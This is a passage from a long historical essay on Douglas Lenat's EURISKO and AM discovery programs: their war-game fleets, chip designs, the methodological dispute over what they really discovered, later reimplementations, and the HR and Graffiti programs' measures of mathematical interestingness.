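The organizers banned repairs for the next tournament, which made the lifeboat almost worthless. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers announced the final rules only a week or so beforehand, which would not have been enough time for the program in the first year. But EURISKO still had its more general design rules, and it used the one about nearly extreme values to quickly design a ship with almost no defences. This ship had a key role in the new fleet, most of which was fast and had no armour. The fleet won, and again the last opponent resigned without firing.

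*Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes a regional contest earlier in 1982 whose organizers announced a dozen rule changes a couple of days before it began. Battles would now last at most 40 exchanges of fire, and the side that did more damage, measured in money, would win. EURISKO built 40 large ships with huge weapons and no defences, and sent one forward in each exchange. The enemy sank each ship, but defences were normally the most expensive part of a ship, so EURISKO lost less money than its opponent and won this contest too.

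This is fairly good evidence that the program had learned something about the game as well as finding one lucky fleet. The evidence would be stronger if other people could examine the 1982 fleets. The game's magazine published the 1981 fleet, but *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's attempt to check the history, could not find a listing for 1982.

Players also disagree about how much the organizers changed the rules because of EURISKO. The ban on repairs looks like a response to it. But the contest's rule booklet had already scheduled a higher level of technology for each year from 1981 to 1983. According to one player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, this made agility and large guns much cheaper in 1982, so it may partly explain why the second fleet was fast.

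Accounts differ on how Lenat's entries ended. In a paper he revised in October 1982, Lenat looked forward to the 1983 tournament. He later told Johnson that the organizers had "basically asked us not to compete again" and had said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won. In a thread begun by doomhunk, *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, some players remember a ban, while others say the organizers persuaded him to stay away. One had read that he received an honorary admiral's title in return, but Lenat's paper dates that title to his first win. None of the players cites a statement from the organizers.

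### How much of the win was EURISKO's

By his 1983 paper, Lenat had run EURISKO on the game for 1,300 hours of processor time, stopping to review its rules about every 12 hours. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. In his view, EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, while he recognized the importance of the rest and caught mistakes that would have wasted a lot of time.

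Johnson's 1984 report, which also depends on Lenat's word, gives the same account and adds that EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles. According to Mark Clark, one of the players in the 1995 discussion, the magazine that printed the 1981 fleet called it the "most unique" and did not mention a computer. The magazine therefore confirms which fleet Lenat entered, but not how he arrived at it.

Lenat described the second-place fleet as similar to EURISKO's but less extreme, so at least one other entrant had seen that many small, heavily armoured ships would beat 20 giants. *Note to Self* argues that this fleet would also have defeated all the conventional ones. It also notes that there were three national-level tournaments in 1981, with different winners and no play-off between them. Lenat called EURISKO the top-ranked player in the country, but it had beaten only the players at one convention.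 According to *Note to Self*, it would probably have beaten the other two winners as well.

One player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* calls the work behind EURISKO's fleet "a fairly trivial computing exercise" and argues that the referee should have disqualified the fleet because its ships needed disposable fuel tanks to travel as far as the rules required. Others reply that the rules allowed these tanks until 1983, which fits Lenat's statement that the organizers removed them that year. They also ask why nobody else did the same in 1981 if it was so easy.

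Another objection is that most of EURISKO's success may be due to the simulator. Elsewhere in the forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*, a player who has written code for such battles argues that running fleets against each other quickly is enough, because a person can soon see from the trends what to change. Another replies that calculating damage is easy but deciding which ships to hold back is not. Both doubts could apply to EURISKO, since a crude simulator would have missed the value of the special ships, and a good one would have made Lenat's own task much easier.

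The natural test would be to run a simpler program that makes changes at random, with the same simulator and the same amount of time. Lenat did not report such a comparison for the fleets. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, an online discussion, proposes repeating the win with publicly known methods. One participant asked how anyone would know if they had succeeded without the other entrants' fleets to compete against.

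Lenat did compare EURISKO's rules with random changes in another field, a simulation of evolution in which the fittest animals produced altered offspring. EURISKO identified changes that tended to help when they occurred together, such as thicker fur and a thicker layer of fat, and made those combinations more likely. Lenat wrote that the animals improved quickly under these rules and hardly at all when the changes were random. This supports the idea that EURISKO's rules contributed something beyond the simulator, although he gave no figures in the paper.

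### Chips with more than one floor

The chip project began in July 1981, just after the first tournament. Engineers had learned to melt a thin film of silicon with a laser so that it hardened into material good enough for transistors. They could then build a second layer of circuits on top of the first. James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had made some of the first chips of this kind, but hardly anyone yet knew how to design them.

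In the first of three experiments, EURISKO combined different materials and simulated how electric charge moved through them. It soon produced the diode and several common transistors. This did not surprise Lenat and colleagues, because they had chosen the building blocks with those devices in mind. Gibbons decided that the program was working at too detailed a level.

They then simplified the problem by treating a chip as a stack of equal tiles, each made of one of five kinds of material. The basic device was a switch with a channel tile between two "n" tiles and a metal tile above the channel. A high voltage on the metal let current pass between the n tiles. With two "p" tiles instead, current passed when the voltage was low.

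EURISKO first tried arrangements of tiles systematically. It reported a very compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, but the researchers could not see how it worked, so they built a model out of bathroom tiles. It turned out that EURISKO had introduced a bug while modifying its own code that made it treat the right-hand edge of the circuit as if it joined the left-hand edge upside down. The flip-flop would have worked on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist.

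In the third experiment, the researchers gave EURISKO about 100 heuristics, including general ones from its earlier work. One of these was to make a valuable object more symmetrical. EURISKO applied it to the basic switch, which had metal above the channel, by adding metal below the channel. Current now passed between the n tiles if either piece of metal had a high voltage, so the device computed OR. The same device with p tiles let current pass unless both voltages were high, so it computed NAND.

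A few steps later, EURISKO placed a pair of n tiles and a pair of p tiles around the same channel, like the arms of a cross, with metal above and below. This device computed OR and NAND at the same time. It needed only seven tiles. Neighbouring devices could share tiles, so a large array needed on average only one tile of each kind per device. Gibbons built it successfully in his laboratory in April 1982.

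The symmetry heuristic produced 12 devices at first, and the researchers considered six of them exceptionally valuable. Gibbons had already invented one independently and used it in his first layered chip. This suggests that EURISKO produced devices an expert would value, though not all were new. In *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD*, Stefik and de Kleer (1983) also wrote that the program had discovered "several novel devices", but they did not explain how they had judged this.

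The published figures make it hard to say how much the heuristics helped. Lenat and colleagues wrote that thousands of hours of systematic search had convinced them that fewer than one device in a billion was good. But the program took 0.9 seconds per device, so it would have needed about 250,000 hours to examine a billion devices. Elsewhere in the article, they wrote that the heuristics raised the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 10. In 1983, Lenat put the rate at about one interesting device in 500 plausible candidates.

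These differences matter because the heuristics slowed the program to about 30 seconds per device. At a rate of one in 10, it would find a good device every five minutes, compared with every two and a half hours for a systematic search that succeeded once in 10,000 tries. At one in 500, it would take over four hours to find one, longer than the systematic search. The rate probably fell after the first dozen devices, once the program had found the simplest symmetrical designs, but neither paper gives enough detail to check.

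### What the program did not have to judge

The researchers stated in advance what would make a chip design interesting. A design counted as interesting if it did a known job in less space or time, used less power or fewer parts, or was easier to manufacture. It also counted if it had a memory or responded nonlinearly to its input. A device that was better in one of these respects was worth saving even if slightly worse in others. One criterion was computing two known functions in much less space than two separate devices would need, which almost exactly describes the device for OR and NAND.

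EURISKO could measure many of these things by simulating the circuit, and Gibbons could then find out whether the design worked in silicon. The article mentions that the program could, very rarely, produce new criteria, but gives no example. The standard in the war game was even simpler, because the better fleet was the one that won.

Lenat thought that such tests were essential. In his 1983 paper he listed the features that make a field suitable for automated discovery, and one was that the program must be able to run or simulate experiments. *The Nature of Heuristics* had already called this the most restrictive requirement, since few fields let a computer gather data automatically.

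He also recommended little-explored fields with many kinds of objects and operations, plenty of useful rules of thumb, and no reliable algorithm for the whole job. The way the program recorded its ideas should suit its methods of changing them, as he had learned when he broke up his page-long heuristics. There should be too many possibilities for a person to search by hand, but not so many that good ones almost never turn up. Nobody would need an AI program to find an interesting chip design if one in five were interesting, and the computers of the 1980s could not find one if only one in a billion were.

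Lenat found that the war game and chip design, where EURISKO had discovered valuable new concepts and heuristics, fitted this list best. He admitted that the argument was circular, because he had drawn up the list from those same experiences. The program's results in mathematics may have been weaker because the field was too well explored, as Lenat suggested, or because it had no equivalent of a battle to show which new concept was better. The successes are therefore weaker evidence of whether EURISKO could judge interest unaided.

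A defender of EURISKO could reply that the simulator showed only which fleet won, not why, and two fleets might differ in dozens of ways. EURISKO had to identify which differences mattered and which lessons to keep, and the 1982 contests suggest that it kept some good ones. This is a real achievement, but EURISKO could test most of these lessons by running more battles, and Lenat deleted some of the bad ones himself.

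The lifeboat's value was harder for the program to detect because its fleet had done terribly, and that overall result gave little reason to keep the lifeboat. Lenat's 1983 paper describes how the lifeboat became part of the program's design strategy but does not say who first saw its importance. According to the 1982 article, Lenat noticed the lifeboat one morning while reading the night's results, and he made sure that the tournament fleet included one because EURISKO had not fully recognized its value.

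## The dispute over how much AM and EURISKO discovered

In the early 1980s, Lenat told Stephen Wolfram, who had just written an early computer algebra program, that AM had discovered nontrivial theorems. Wolfram asked, "What did you put in?" and "What did you get out?" In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls being quite dismissive.

Lenat had asked much the same thing himself. In *Evaluating AM*, a chapter of his thesis, he wondered whether to judge the program by its results, the path it took to them, or the difference between what it started and ended with. He also worried that his heuristics might lead AM towards a known result without his intending it. For example, someone who already knows about primes might think it natural to write a rule that favours numbers with very few divisors.

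Measuring how much a program discovered requires a full account of what it started with. Two British computer scientists searched Lenat's publications for such an account.

### What Ritchie and Hanna found missing

In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider problem in AI research. A researcher would write a large program, show some impressive printouts, and publish a theory of how the program worked, but the theory might not match the program in detail. Ritchie and Hanna objected that because the program's existence seemed to justify the theory, nobody examined the theory in any other way.

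Lenat drafted a reply almost two years before the critics' article appeared. The draft, in a file dated October 29, 1982, survives in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford computer files. He wrote that looking at AM's code again "sends shivers down my spine", and that he strongly agreed with the critics' moral but wished they had dissected somebody else's program. He later published a fuller reply with John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox. They presented a short version, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983), at a conference, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed the long version in 1984, directly after the criticism.

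One complaint was about AM's control structure. Lenat had written that it consisted entirely of repeatedly taking the top task from the agenda and trying to carry it out. But some of his published rules had conditions such as "after trying to find examples", which depend on what the program has already done. Ritchie and Hanna doubted that a simple loop over independent rules could handle such conditions.

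In his draft, Lenat explained that AM ran the relevant rules in order and then ran them all again, keeping a detailed trace. On the second pass, a rule could check whether any other rule had found anything. AM also had a separate list of rules for suggesting new tasks, and it ran the entire list whenever the rating of the top task fell below a slowly changing threshold. Lenat insisted that he had described the control structure correctly and that only some of the rules were complicated. This is hard to accept, since a second pass and a threshold for switching to other rules are ordinary parts of a control structure. His answer makes AM less mysterious, but it also shows that the critics had found a real gap in his description.

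They also doubted whether AM's 243 heuristics were really separate. Lenat replied that what the thesis described as three rules for finding examples of a concept might be a single large lump of code in the program. If each lump counts as one rule, AM had about 150. The number matters little, but the lumps would have made AM harder to study. To find out whether one of the three rules was important, a researcher would want to remove it and run the program again, which is difficult when it shares code with the other two.

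Other rules used words that the thesis never defined. One applied when two expressions were "structurally similar", and another replaced a value with a "very similar" one. Lenat and Brown explained that the thesis had left out the code behind such words because most of it was trivial, and that condensing the code into short English phrases had lost many exceptions.

Lenat and Brown then made the most damaging concession in the dispute, admitting that they had realized only while writing their reply that the code for ideas such as "similar to" and "not often" itself contained "a large amount of heuristic knowledge". Similarity between concepts is a subtle idea, and a trivial definition worked for AM only because Lenat had fitted it to elementary mathematics.

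Lenat published figures for some rules. One rule, for instance, was to generalize a test that succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. But another rule made certain conjectures interesting if they were "frequently used", without giving the number of uses required or the amount by which the score should rise. AM might spend much of a run on such conjectures if five uses were enough, but ignore them if it took fifty.

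Ritchie and Hanna also drew attention to the user's influence on AM. One published rule raised the priority of every task involving a concept the user had recently mentioned. This rule could not create a concept, but AM had time for only a few of its possible tasks, so a hint about what to do next was useful. Ritchie and Hanna concluded that much of the discovery might have come from something other than the rules Lenat credited.

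Finally, other researchers could not easily run AM themselves. Lenat and Brown accepted that "the code ought to have been provided". The thesis had named the files and the Stanford computer that held them, and, in a passage quoted by White_Flame, Lenat told anyone who wanted to "steal AM" to take all four files. But this was only practical for people with access to that computer, and the program kept changing, so even someone who copied the files might not have had the version that produced the published results. According to Lenat's draft, the rules for suggesting tasks moved from one part of the program to another from month to month. Lenat and Brown blamed some of the thesis's inconsistencies on these changes, many of which Lenat had made just to save memory.

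### How AM got from lists to numbers

AM's discovery of numbers is a good test of these complaints, because all its later work on primes and factorization depended on it. Lenat gave AM a short Lisp program for deciding whether two lists are equal. In English, it was roughly:

Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if neither is empty and both their first items and the rest of the lists are equal.

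AM generalized this by dropping the condition about first items. That small deletion turned a test for equality into a test for whether two lists have the same number of items. The new program removes an item from each list, without comparing them, until a list runs out. It answers yes for (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) because both lists run out together, and no for (a, b) and (x, y, z) because the first list runs out sooner.

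AM then used an operation called CANONIZE, which takes a strict test and a looser one and looks for a standard form. Here it looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. AM found that it could replace every item with the symbol T, so that (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both became (T, T, T). Lenat named the resulting class of lists "Numbers". Another rule restricted AM's existing operations to this class. For example, joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives a list of five Ts, which amounts to adding 2 and 3.

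Haase analyzed this step in 1987 after partly reimplementing AM and EURISKO at MIT. The CANONIZE code could recognize only a few simple differences between lists, such as a change in the order of items or an item being added, deleted or altered, although Lenat had described it as a general method for any pair of related tests. Numbers had no further structure of this kind for it to find. AM used CANONIZE only once, to get from lists to numbers.

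This supports much of what Ritchie and Hanna suspected. A crucial step depended on a special procedure, which the written description made sound more general than it was. Haase added that AM had only produced some lists with interesting properties. It had not represented the classes they stood for, such as all lists with two items or all lists with three. Lenat made that connection when he chose the name.

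However, lists of Ts behave like whole numbers whatever anyone calls them, and AM went on to use them to define multiplication and find primes. The fairest description is probably that AM found a working model of the whole numbers, using a tool that Lenat had built and that was useful for little else.

### Why small edits worked on mathematics

Lenat had begun the AM project as a thesis on automatic programming. In his 1982 draft, he wrote that a fundamental source of AM's power was the low-level work of writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. He and Brown developed this idea into a new explanation of AM's success.

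Many mathematical ideas have very short definitions in Lisp, because Lisp has mathematical foundations and its basic operations handle lists and functions well. If a program drops a condition from one of these definitions, swaps one function for another, or feeds a function's output into a second function, the result is often another mathematical idea. For example, deleting the condition about first items from the definition of list equality gives "same size". Some edits work less well. If AM had instead deleted the condition about the rest of the lists, it would have defined "has the same first item", which Lenat recorded as a bad generalization of equality. But even this is a clear concept that a program can test on examples.

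Heuristics do not have this advantage. One heuristic is to generalize any test that rarely succeeds. AM reached a related mathematical idea by deleting a condition from equality, but deleting the condition from this heuristic defeats its purpose, because the program then generalizes every test. It might generalize "has the same number of items" to "both lists are empty or neither is", and a round or two later to a test that every pair of lists passes. The edited rule still runs without an error, so it keeps filling the agenda with useless tasks.

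Lenat and Brown thought this explained why AM's methods had worked on mathematics but failed on heuristics until Lenat broke the heuristics into small slots. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), they wrote that AI researchers had concentrated on tools that help people enter knowledge into programs, but that finding a suitable representation was "just as serious" a bottleneck. They wanted EURISKO to keep inventing new kinds of slots so that its representation would stay natural as it entered new fields.

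This account can also be read as explaining AM's success away, because a program doesn't need much judgement to find mathematics if short Lisp programs are full of it. Lenat conceded that any system that wrote enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as mathematical concepts as sophisticated as AM's. The observer would then be doing part of the discovering. Lenat still thought this property of Lisp was interesting in itself and suggested looking for other languages in which short random programs are often useful.

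How much credit AM's heuristics deserve depends on how common good concepts were among the possible edits. Johnson reported that AM's hit rate began at 62.5 percent. That is only slightly better than random choice if half of all possible edits gave a worthwhile concept, but far better if only one in a hundred did. Lenat and Brown's argument suggests that the share was high, but the share cannot be calculated from it.

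Haase wrote in a 1986 memo that AM's first definition of multiplication was one edit away from its starting concepts, and that the operation for finding a number's divisors was only five away. If a program had ten possible edits at each step, it would have about 100,000 sequences of five to try. At ten seconds each, this would take about 12 days, which is much longer than AM's runs of a few hours but quite possible for a patient researcher. Haase agreed that an exhaustive search would eventually have found both operations.

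Haase did not think this made AM trivial. An exhaustive search would have produced multiplication as one item in a very long list, with nothing to mark it as important. AM first defined numbers, which led it to examine operations on numbers, and then defined primes and identified them as interesting. Haase therefore called Lenat and Brown's analysis correct but incomplete, and gave at least equal credit to AM's use of its results as starting points for further work.

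### Cyrano and concepts a program can use again

Haase had reached this view by building his own program, Cyrano, which he described as a "thoughtful reimplementation" of EURISKO. His first version stayed very close to Lenat's published design and led him to two requirements that Lenat had not stated.

Haase required a discovery program to record explicitly everything it has found. CANONIZE relied on the fact that having the same size divides all lists into separate groups, but it never stored that fact, so no other rule could use it. Haase also required that the rules that form concepts be able to work on the new concepts they produce. AM's rule for overlapping classes met this requirement. If some but not most members of one class also belonged to another, the rule defined the overlap as a new class, which could itself overlap with other classes. This rule led AM to the primes. AM found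 that some but not most factorizations had exactly two factors, made a class of those, and examined the numbers they came from.

Cyrano's replacement for CANONIZE defined the groups as classes. For example, it would create the class of all lists with five items, where AM had created a single list of five Ts. Any operation on lists then carried over to the new classes, so joining lists automatically became addition. Because these classes were ordinary concepts, Cyrano could in principle group them again. Grouping the numbers by their remainder when divided by 12 would give it the arithmetic of a clock face.

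To make this work, Haase gave up the records and slots he had copied from EURISKO. He replaced them with a language in which every new concept was either a type of object or a mapping between types. The language automatically inferred some relations between types, such as when everything in one type must also belong to another. In EURISKO, Lenat had relied on heuristics about heuristics to keep the program's rules suited to its new concepts. Haase wanted the representation to guarantee much of this from the start, though he thought a program would still have to revise its search methods as it gained concepts.

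By 1986, Haase's program Cyrano had got from set theory to numbers and several operations on them. This shows that another researcher could learn enough from Lenat's work to build a program that took a similar route. It is weaker evidence that such programs discover things, because Haase knew about numbers, and about AM's path to them, when he designed Cyrano. He hoped the program would reach clock arithmetic and take other further steps as it progressed. He continued the work in his doctoral thesis, *Invention and exploration in discovery* (1990), which also reconstructed AM.

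### A missing experiment

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, was frustrated that such a long argument had produced so few tests. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) pointed out that Lenat had given three different explanations of what helped or limited AM. In his thesis, Lenat credited the heuristics. With Brown, he credited the match between Lisp and mathematics. In a 1987 paper with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, he blamed the program's limits on its lack of everyday knowledge. Dietterich wrote that nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations, so more than ten years after AM, researchers still did not understand why it had worked.

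The contents list of Lenat's thesis includes experiments in which he removed or added starting concepts and changed their Worths. Dietterich wanted follow-up studies that could decide between the explanations, and he called their absence a methodological failure of AI as a field.

He was also starting to test his own explanation. He suspected that AM's operations for creating concepts generated a space in which interesting mathematics was common. On this view, the heuristics hardly mattered, because trying every combination would take only polynomially more work. Lisp did not matter either, because AM very rarely edited the code of its definitions, so any other representation would have worked as well.

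His main evidence was a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University. Shen wrote a set of operations for making new functions from old ones and applied them by brute force. They produced functions including addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, squares, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms, without inspecting the definitions of the starting concepts.

This is a serious problem for the claim that AM needed its heuristics to find arithmetic. But everything on Dietterich's list is an operation. He did not mention primes, unique factorization or Goldbach's conjecture, which required AM to find a class of numbers and a pattern in it. Shen also chose his operations after AM had shown which results were worth reaching, so the operations may contain some of the knowledge that was in AM's heuristics. And after a brute-force search, somebody still has to pick out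 the logarithm from everything else the program has produced.

Dietterich's claim that AM rarely edited code also conflicts with Lenat's statement that writing and testing small Lisp programs was fundamental to AM. Someone with the program's source code could settle this by counting how often AM edited code.

### Why Lenat turned to common sense

Lenat moved on without doing these experiments. In July 1984, a month before the exchange with Ritchie and Hanna appeared in print, he began a project called Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies. Cyc was meant to record the everyday knowledge people take for granted, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once, in a form a computer could reason with.

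Lenat had come to believe that programs like AM would always run out of discoveries to make. By his estimate, each of AM's discoveries drew on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. The two figures cancel out, so a program with 250 heuristics would make about 250 discoveries before running out. EURISKO was supposed to escape this limit by finding more heuristics, but it found them slowly. In the 1987 paper, as Dietterich quotes it, Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that the ultimate limitation had been the need for "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine", rather than computer time or the need to learn new representations.

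This argument has some merit, because a program can only draw analogies from things it knows about, and EURISKO knew very little outside a few technical subjects. With more general knowledge, it might have found useful analogies when its rules for mathematics stopped producing results. Dietterich answered that such knowledge was irrelevant because AM had succeeded without it, but this doesn't explain why AM stopped, which Lenat and Feigenbaum were also trying to explain.

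Still, the results from AM and EURISKO did not show that a lack of common sense was what limited them. Lenat himself had suggested that EURISKO did well in the war game partly because it had no common sense to mislead it. He had not reported comparing the program with and without a large store of everyday facts, and in 1984 he could not have done so because no such store existed.

White_Flame writes that Lenat intended Cyc as a knowledge assistant for EURISKO's discovery engine. Lenat expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, the program would start learning on its own by reading and doing experiments. Instead, entering knowledge by hand became the main work. Cyc held about a million hand-written statements by 1994 and about 24.5 million by 2017, and its commercial users mostly wanted it for combining databases and answering questions. Lenat worked on it until his death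 in 2023.

### The recovered code

Lenat said in later years that he had kept no copy of AM or EURISKO. On November 24, 2023, White_Flame was discussing online how odd it was that Lenat's thesis had invited readers to take AM, given how protective he later became. "AM" is too common to be a useful search term, but the thesis also named the files, including TOP6, CON6 and UTIL6. A search for those names led to SAILDART, where Lenat's old directory contained AM, EURISKO and files for the war game. A password had protected the directory while he was alive.

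Both programs are written in Interlisp, a version of Lisp from the 1970s. By coincidence, volunteers had been reviving a later system, Medley Interlisp. Sengul (2024) reports that Medley now works on current computers and in a web browser. According to White_Flame, a programmer called seveno4 loaded EURISKO into Medley and got it running "with almost no changes". seveno4 posted instructions for compiling the program, starting it, and setting how much it prints about what it is doing, on a scale from 0 to 100.

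These two programmers report only that EURISKO runs again. Neither describes repeating its long mathematical run, its winning fleets or its chip designs. White_Flame's page does not report anyone running AM. A commenter on Hacker News dates the working copy of EURISKO to 1981. If so, it may lack heuristics and slots behind the results that Lenat published in 1983. Another commenter, who had read the source of both programs, found AM's code "pretty damn unreadable" despite its many comments. The same commenter found EURISKO's code much clearer, but noted that it has no detailed documentation.

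Researchers could answer several of Ritchie and Hanna's questions by reading AM's code, which should contain the definition of "structurally similar", the mechanism of CANONIZE and the blocks of code that Lenat counted as separate rules. To answer Dietterich, they would have to get AM running, make a second version that chooses tasks at random, and compare the concepts both versions find in the same number of steps.

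EURISKO needs a different comparison, a new run of the same code without Lenat's morning reviews of its heuristics, to show what the program's own Worths could do. In the Hacker News discussion, one person asked whether the program had really been improving or whether Lenat had been acting as an oracle, since a random generator will give excellent results if an excellent judge filters its output.

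## HR and FERMAT, where interestingness is a formula

Lenat had left many of the key words in AM's hand-written rules undefined. A formula is more explicit, because its designer must decide exactly what the program counts. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) compared AM with four later programs, some of which had moved toward formulas. Susan Epstein's GT and Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti both worked on graphs, networks of points with lines between some of them. A program by Rajiv Bagai and colleagues worked on plane geometry. The fourth was HR, which Colton, Bundy and Walsh had developed themselves.

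They identified six reasons for a program to count something as interesting. A conjecture should be plausible, meaning that it fits the program's examples. It should also be new, and not just an obvious consequence of an earlier result, and it should be surprising. The mathematician John Conway said that a good conjecture "should be outrageous", and a program can at least avoid statements like "a number is even if and only if it is not not even". A concept's applicability is the share of the program's examples that it covers. Comprehensibility favours short definitions. Finally, a concept or conjecture may be useful for a task that the user has set.

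Someone has to decide whether a high value on each of these measurements makes a concept more or less interesting. A program could rate "even prime" highly because it leads to the theorem that 2 is the only even prime, or poorly because it has just one example. GT discarded new concepts if it found only a few examples of them, whereas one of HR's measures favoured concepts with few examples because they gave shorter descriptions. Bagai's program looked for diagrams that are impossible to draw, such as a parallelogram with parallel diagonals, so its results were about concepts with no examples.

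Colton and colleagues took these standards from the programs and did not test whether mathematicians judge the same way. They pointed out that a program often has to rate a concept as soon as it has made it, whereas how interesting a mathematical idea really is may become clear only much later. They wrote that Fermat's last theorem could easily have ended up in the appendix of a textbook if it had not been so hard to prove.

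### How HR builds and scores a concept

HR stores each concept as a table and makes new concepts with production rules, which are fixed operations for turning one or two tables into another. In *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000) show how HR gets from divisors to primes in two steps. The divisor table has a row for each pairing of a number with one of its divisors, so the number 4 has three rows: (4, 1), (4, 2) and (4, 4). A rule called "size" counts the rows for each number. A rule called "split" then keeps only the numbers with a chosen count. If that count is 2, the numbers left are the primes.

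For this work HR needed only three starting concepts (whole numbers, divisors and multiplication) and ten production rules, far fewer than AM had. It still reinvented every number sequence that AM had found, as well as others such as the powers of 2, which it defined as the numbers with only one odd divisor. But the rules contained a good deal of human knowledge. Colton and colleagues explained that they had derived them by studying the types of concepts found in mathematics, so HR's generator was already biased towards the kinds of concepts mathematicians define.

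HR used scores to choose which concepts to build on. *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 1999) describes three general measures. Parsimony was higher for a concept with a smaller table. Complexity, despite its name, was higher for a concept that took fewer steps to construct. Novelty was low for a concept that sorted the program's examples into the same groups as many other concepts did. "Square number", for instance, sorts the whole numbers into two groups, the squares and the rest.

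HR scored concepts with an explicit formula, a weighted sum of measures each scaled from 0 to 1, but the user had to choose the weights. Suppose one concept scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.2 for parsimony, and a second scores 0.3 and 0.7. If novelty has a weight of 0.8 and parsimony 0.2, the totals are 0.76 and 0.38. If the user swaps the weights, the totals become 0.34 and 0.62, and HR ranks the second concept higher.

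A user could also give HR a target. Colton and colleagues asked it for a way to tell apart all the groups with up to six elements. (A group is a set with an operation that obeys three simple rules. The hours on a clock face, with addition, are an example.) HR found that it was enough to count the triples (a, b, c) for which a ∗ b = c and b ∗ c = a. The researchers had not expected such a simple calculation to work.

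When two concepts had identical tables, HR conjectured that their definitions were equivalent and passed the conjecture to Otter, a theorem prover. If Otter found no proof, a program called MACE looked for a counterexample. A theorem scored higher if its proof was long. It also scored higher if its two definitions had little in common, which HR measured by counting the concepts that went into one definition but not the other. HR then raised the scores of the concepts in high-scoring theorems.

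HR gave a conjecture a difficulty score of zero if neither Otter nor MACE could settle it, even though Colton and colleagues thought such conjectures were probably the most difficult and interesting of all. They chose zero because HR had few ways of making progress on these conjectures, so the interestingness score partly measured what HR could handle.

### What the scores achieved

Colton and colleagues compared the scored search with choosing concepts and rules at random and with working through every option in order. They ran each method for two hours on each of three kinds of algebra. In the scored runs, novelty made up a quarter of a concept's score, and the difficulty and surprise of its theorems made up the rest in equal parts.

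The scored search found theorems with longer proofs in all three algebras. In group theory, the average proof length was 13.6 on Otter's measure, against 12.2 for the exhaustive search and 8.8 for the random one. But the random search found more surprising theorems in all three, even though the scored search was supposed to favour surprise. In group theory, the average surprise score was 2.1 for the random search and 1.7 for the scored one. Colton and colleagues attributed this to the scored search concentrating on particular concepts while the random one searched more widely. They ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The longer proofs show only that HR produced more of something its formula rewarded, which a mathematician might not have preferred.

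HR's work on number sequences came closer to an outside test. The mathematician Neil Sloane maintained an encyclopedia of about 54,000 integer sequences that required new entries to be well defined and interesting. In a ten-minute run, HR produced 233 sequences, of which 51 were already in the encyclopedia. Fourteen of the 51 were among the encyclopedia's 120 "core" sequences, such as the primes and the squares. HR found 40 of the 51 in the first minute, when its definitions were simplest. Colton and colleagues judged that 45 of the 182 new sequences were not worth investigating, including one that was all zeros except for a single 3.

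By 2000 the encyclopedia included 17 of HR's inventions. The earliest was the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. It later turned out that two mathematicians had defined these numbers in 1990. HR also produced the conjecture that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then so is the number of divisors, and its designers proved it. For example, 16 has five divisors (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), which add up to 31, and both 5 and 31 are prime.

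People still did much of the choosing. Colton and colleagues read HR's definitions to decide which sequences to investigate, and submitted only those for which HR had also found an interesting conjecture. HR found these conjectures by comparing a new sequence with the ones in the encyclopedia, which usually gave far too many matches. When it looked for sequences contained in "numbers with a square number of divisors", it found 3,605. Requiring at least three shared terms cut this to 390, while keeping only sequences the encyclopedia labelled "nice" cut the original 3,605 to 34. HR used the same label when it found the conjecture about sums of divisors, so it relied on human judgments of what was interesting as well as its own calculations.

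### Graffiti and the conjecture that adds something

Graffiti had no weighted total. It kept a conjecture only if the conjecture added something to those it already held.

Its conjectures were inequalities between numerical properties of graphs. One was that a graph's chromatic number plus its radius is at most its maximum degree plus the number of points that have that degree. The chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour the points so that no line connects two of the same colour. The radius is the smallest number of steps within which some point can reach all the others, and a point's degree is the number of lines it is on. For four points joined in a row, the conjecture gives 2 + 2 ≤ 2 + 2, so the two sides are equal.

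Colton and colleagues describe the main test, which Fajtlowicz named after the dalmatian. Suppose Graffiti already has two upper limits for some property. On its three stored graphs, one limit gives 5, 8 and 6, and the other gives 7, 6 and 9. Together they show that the property is at most 5, 6 and 6. A new conjecture that gives 6, 7 and 8 doesn't improve on these limits for any graph, so Graffiti discards it even if it is true. Graffiti keeps a conjecture that gives 9, 9 and 4 because it is better on the third graph, although it is worse on the other two.

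Graffiti requires more of a new statement than being different from earlier ones. Once it holds i ≤ j, it rejects i ≤ j + 1, i ≤ j + 2 and so on, although all of these are new and true.

However, the test does not measure whether anyone needs a limit on the property. Fajtlowicz dealt with this by supplying properties that graph theorists already cared about. Many of them take a long time to compute, so any limit on them could be useful. He also left out conjectures he could easily prove and sent promising ones to other mathematicians. By 2000 more than 60 papers had appeared on Graffiti's conjectures, a much larger effect on mathematics than any of the other four programs had.

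### A sensible measure and a trivial concept

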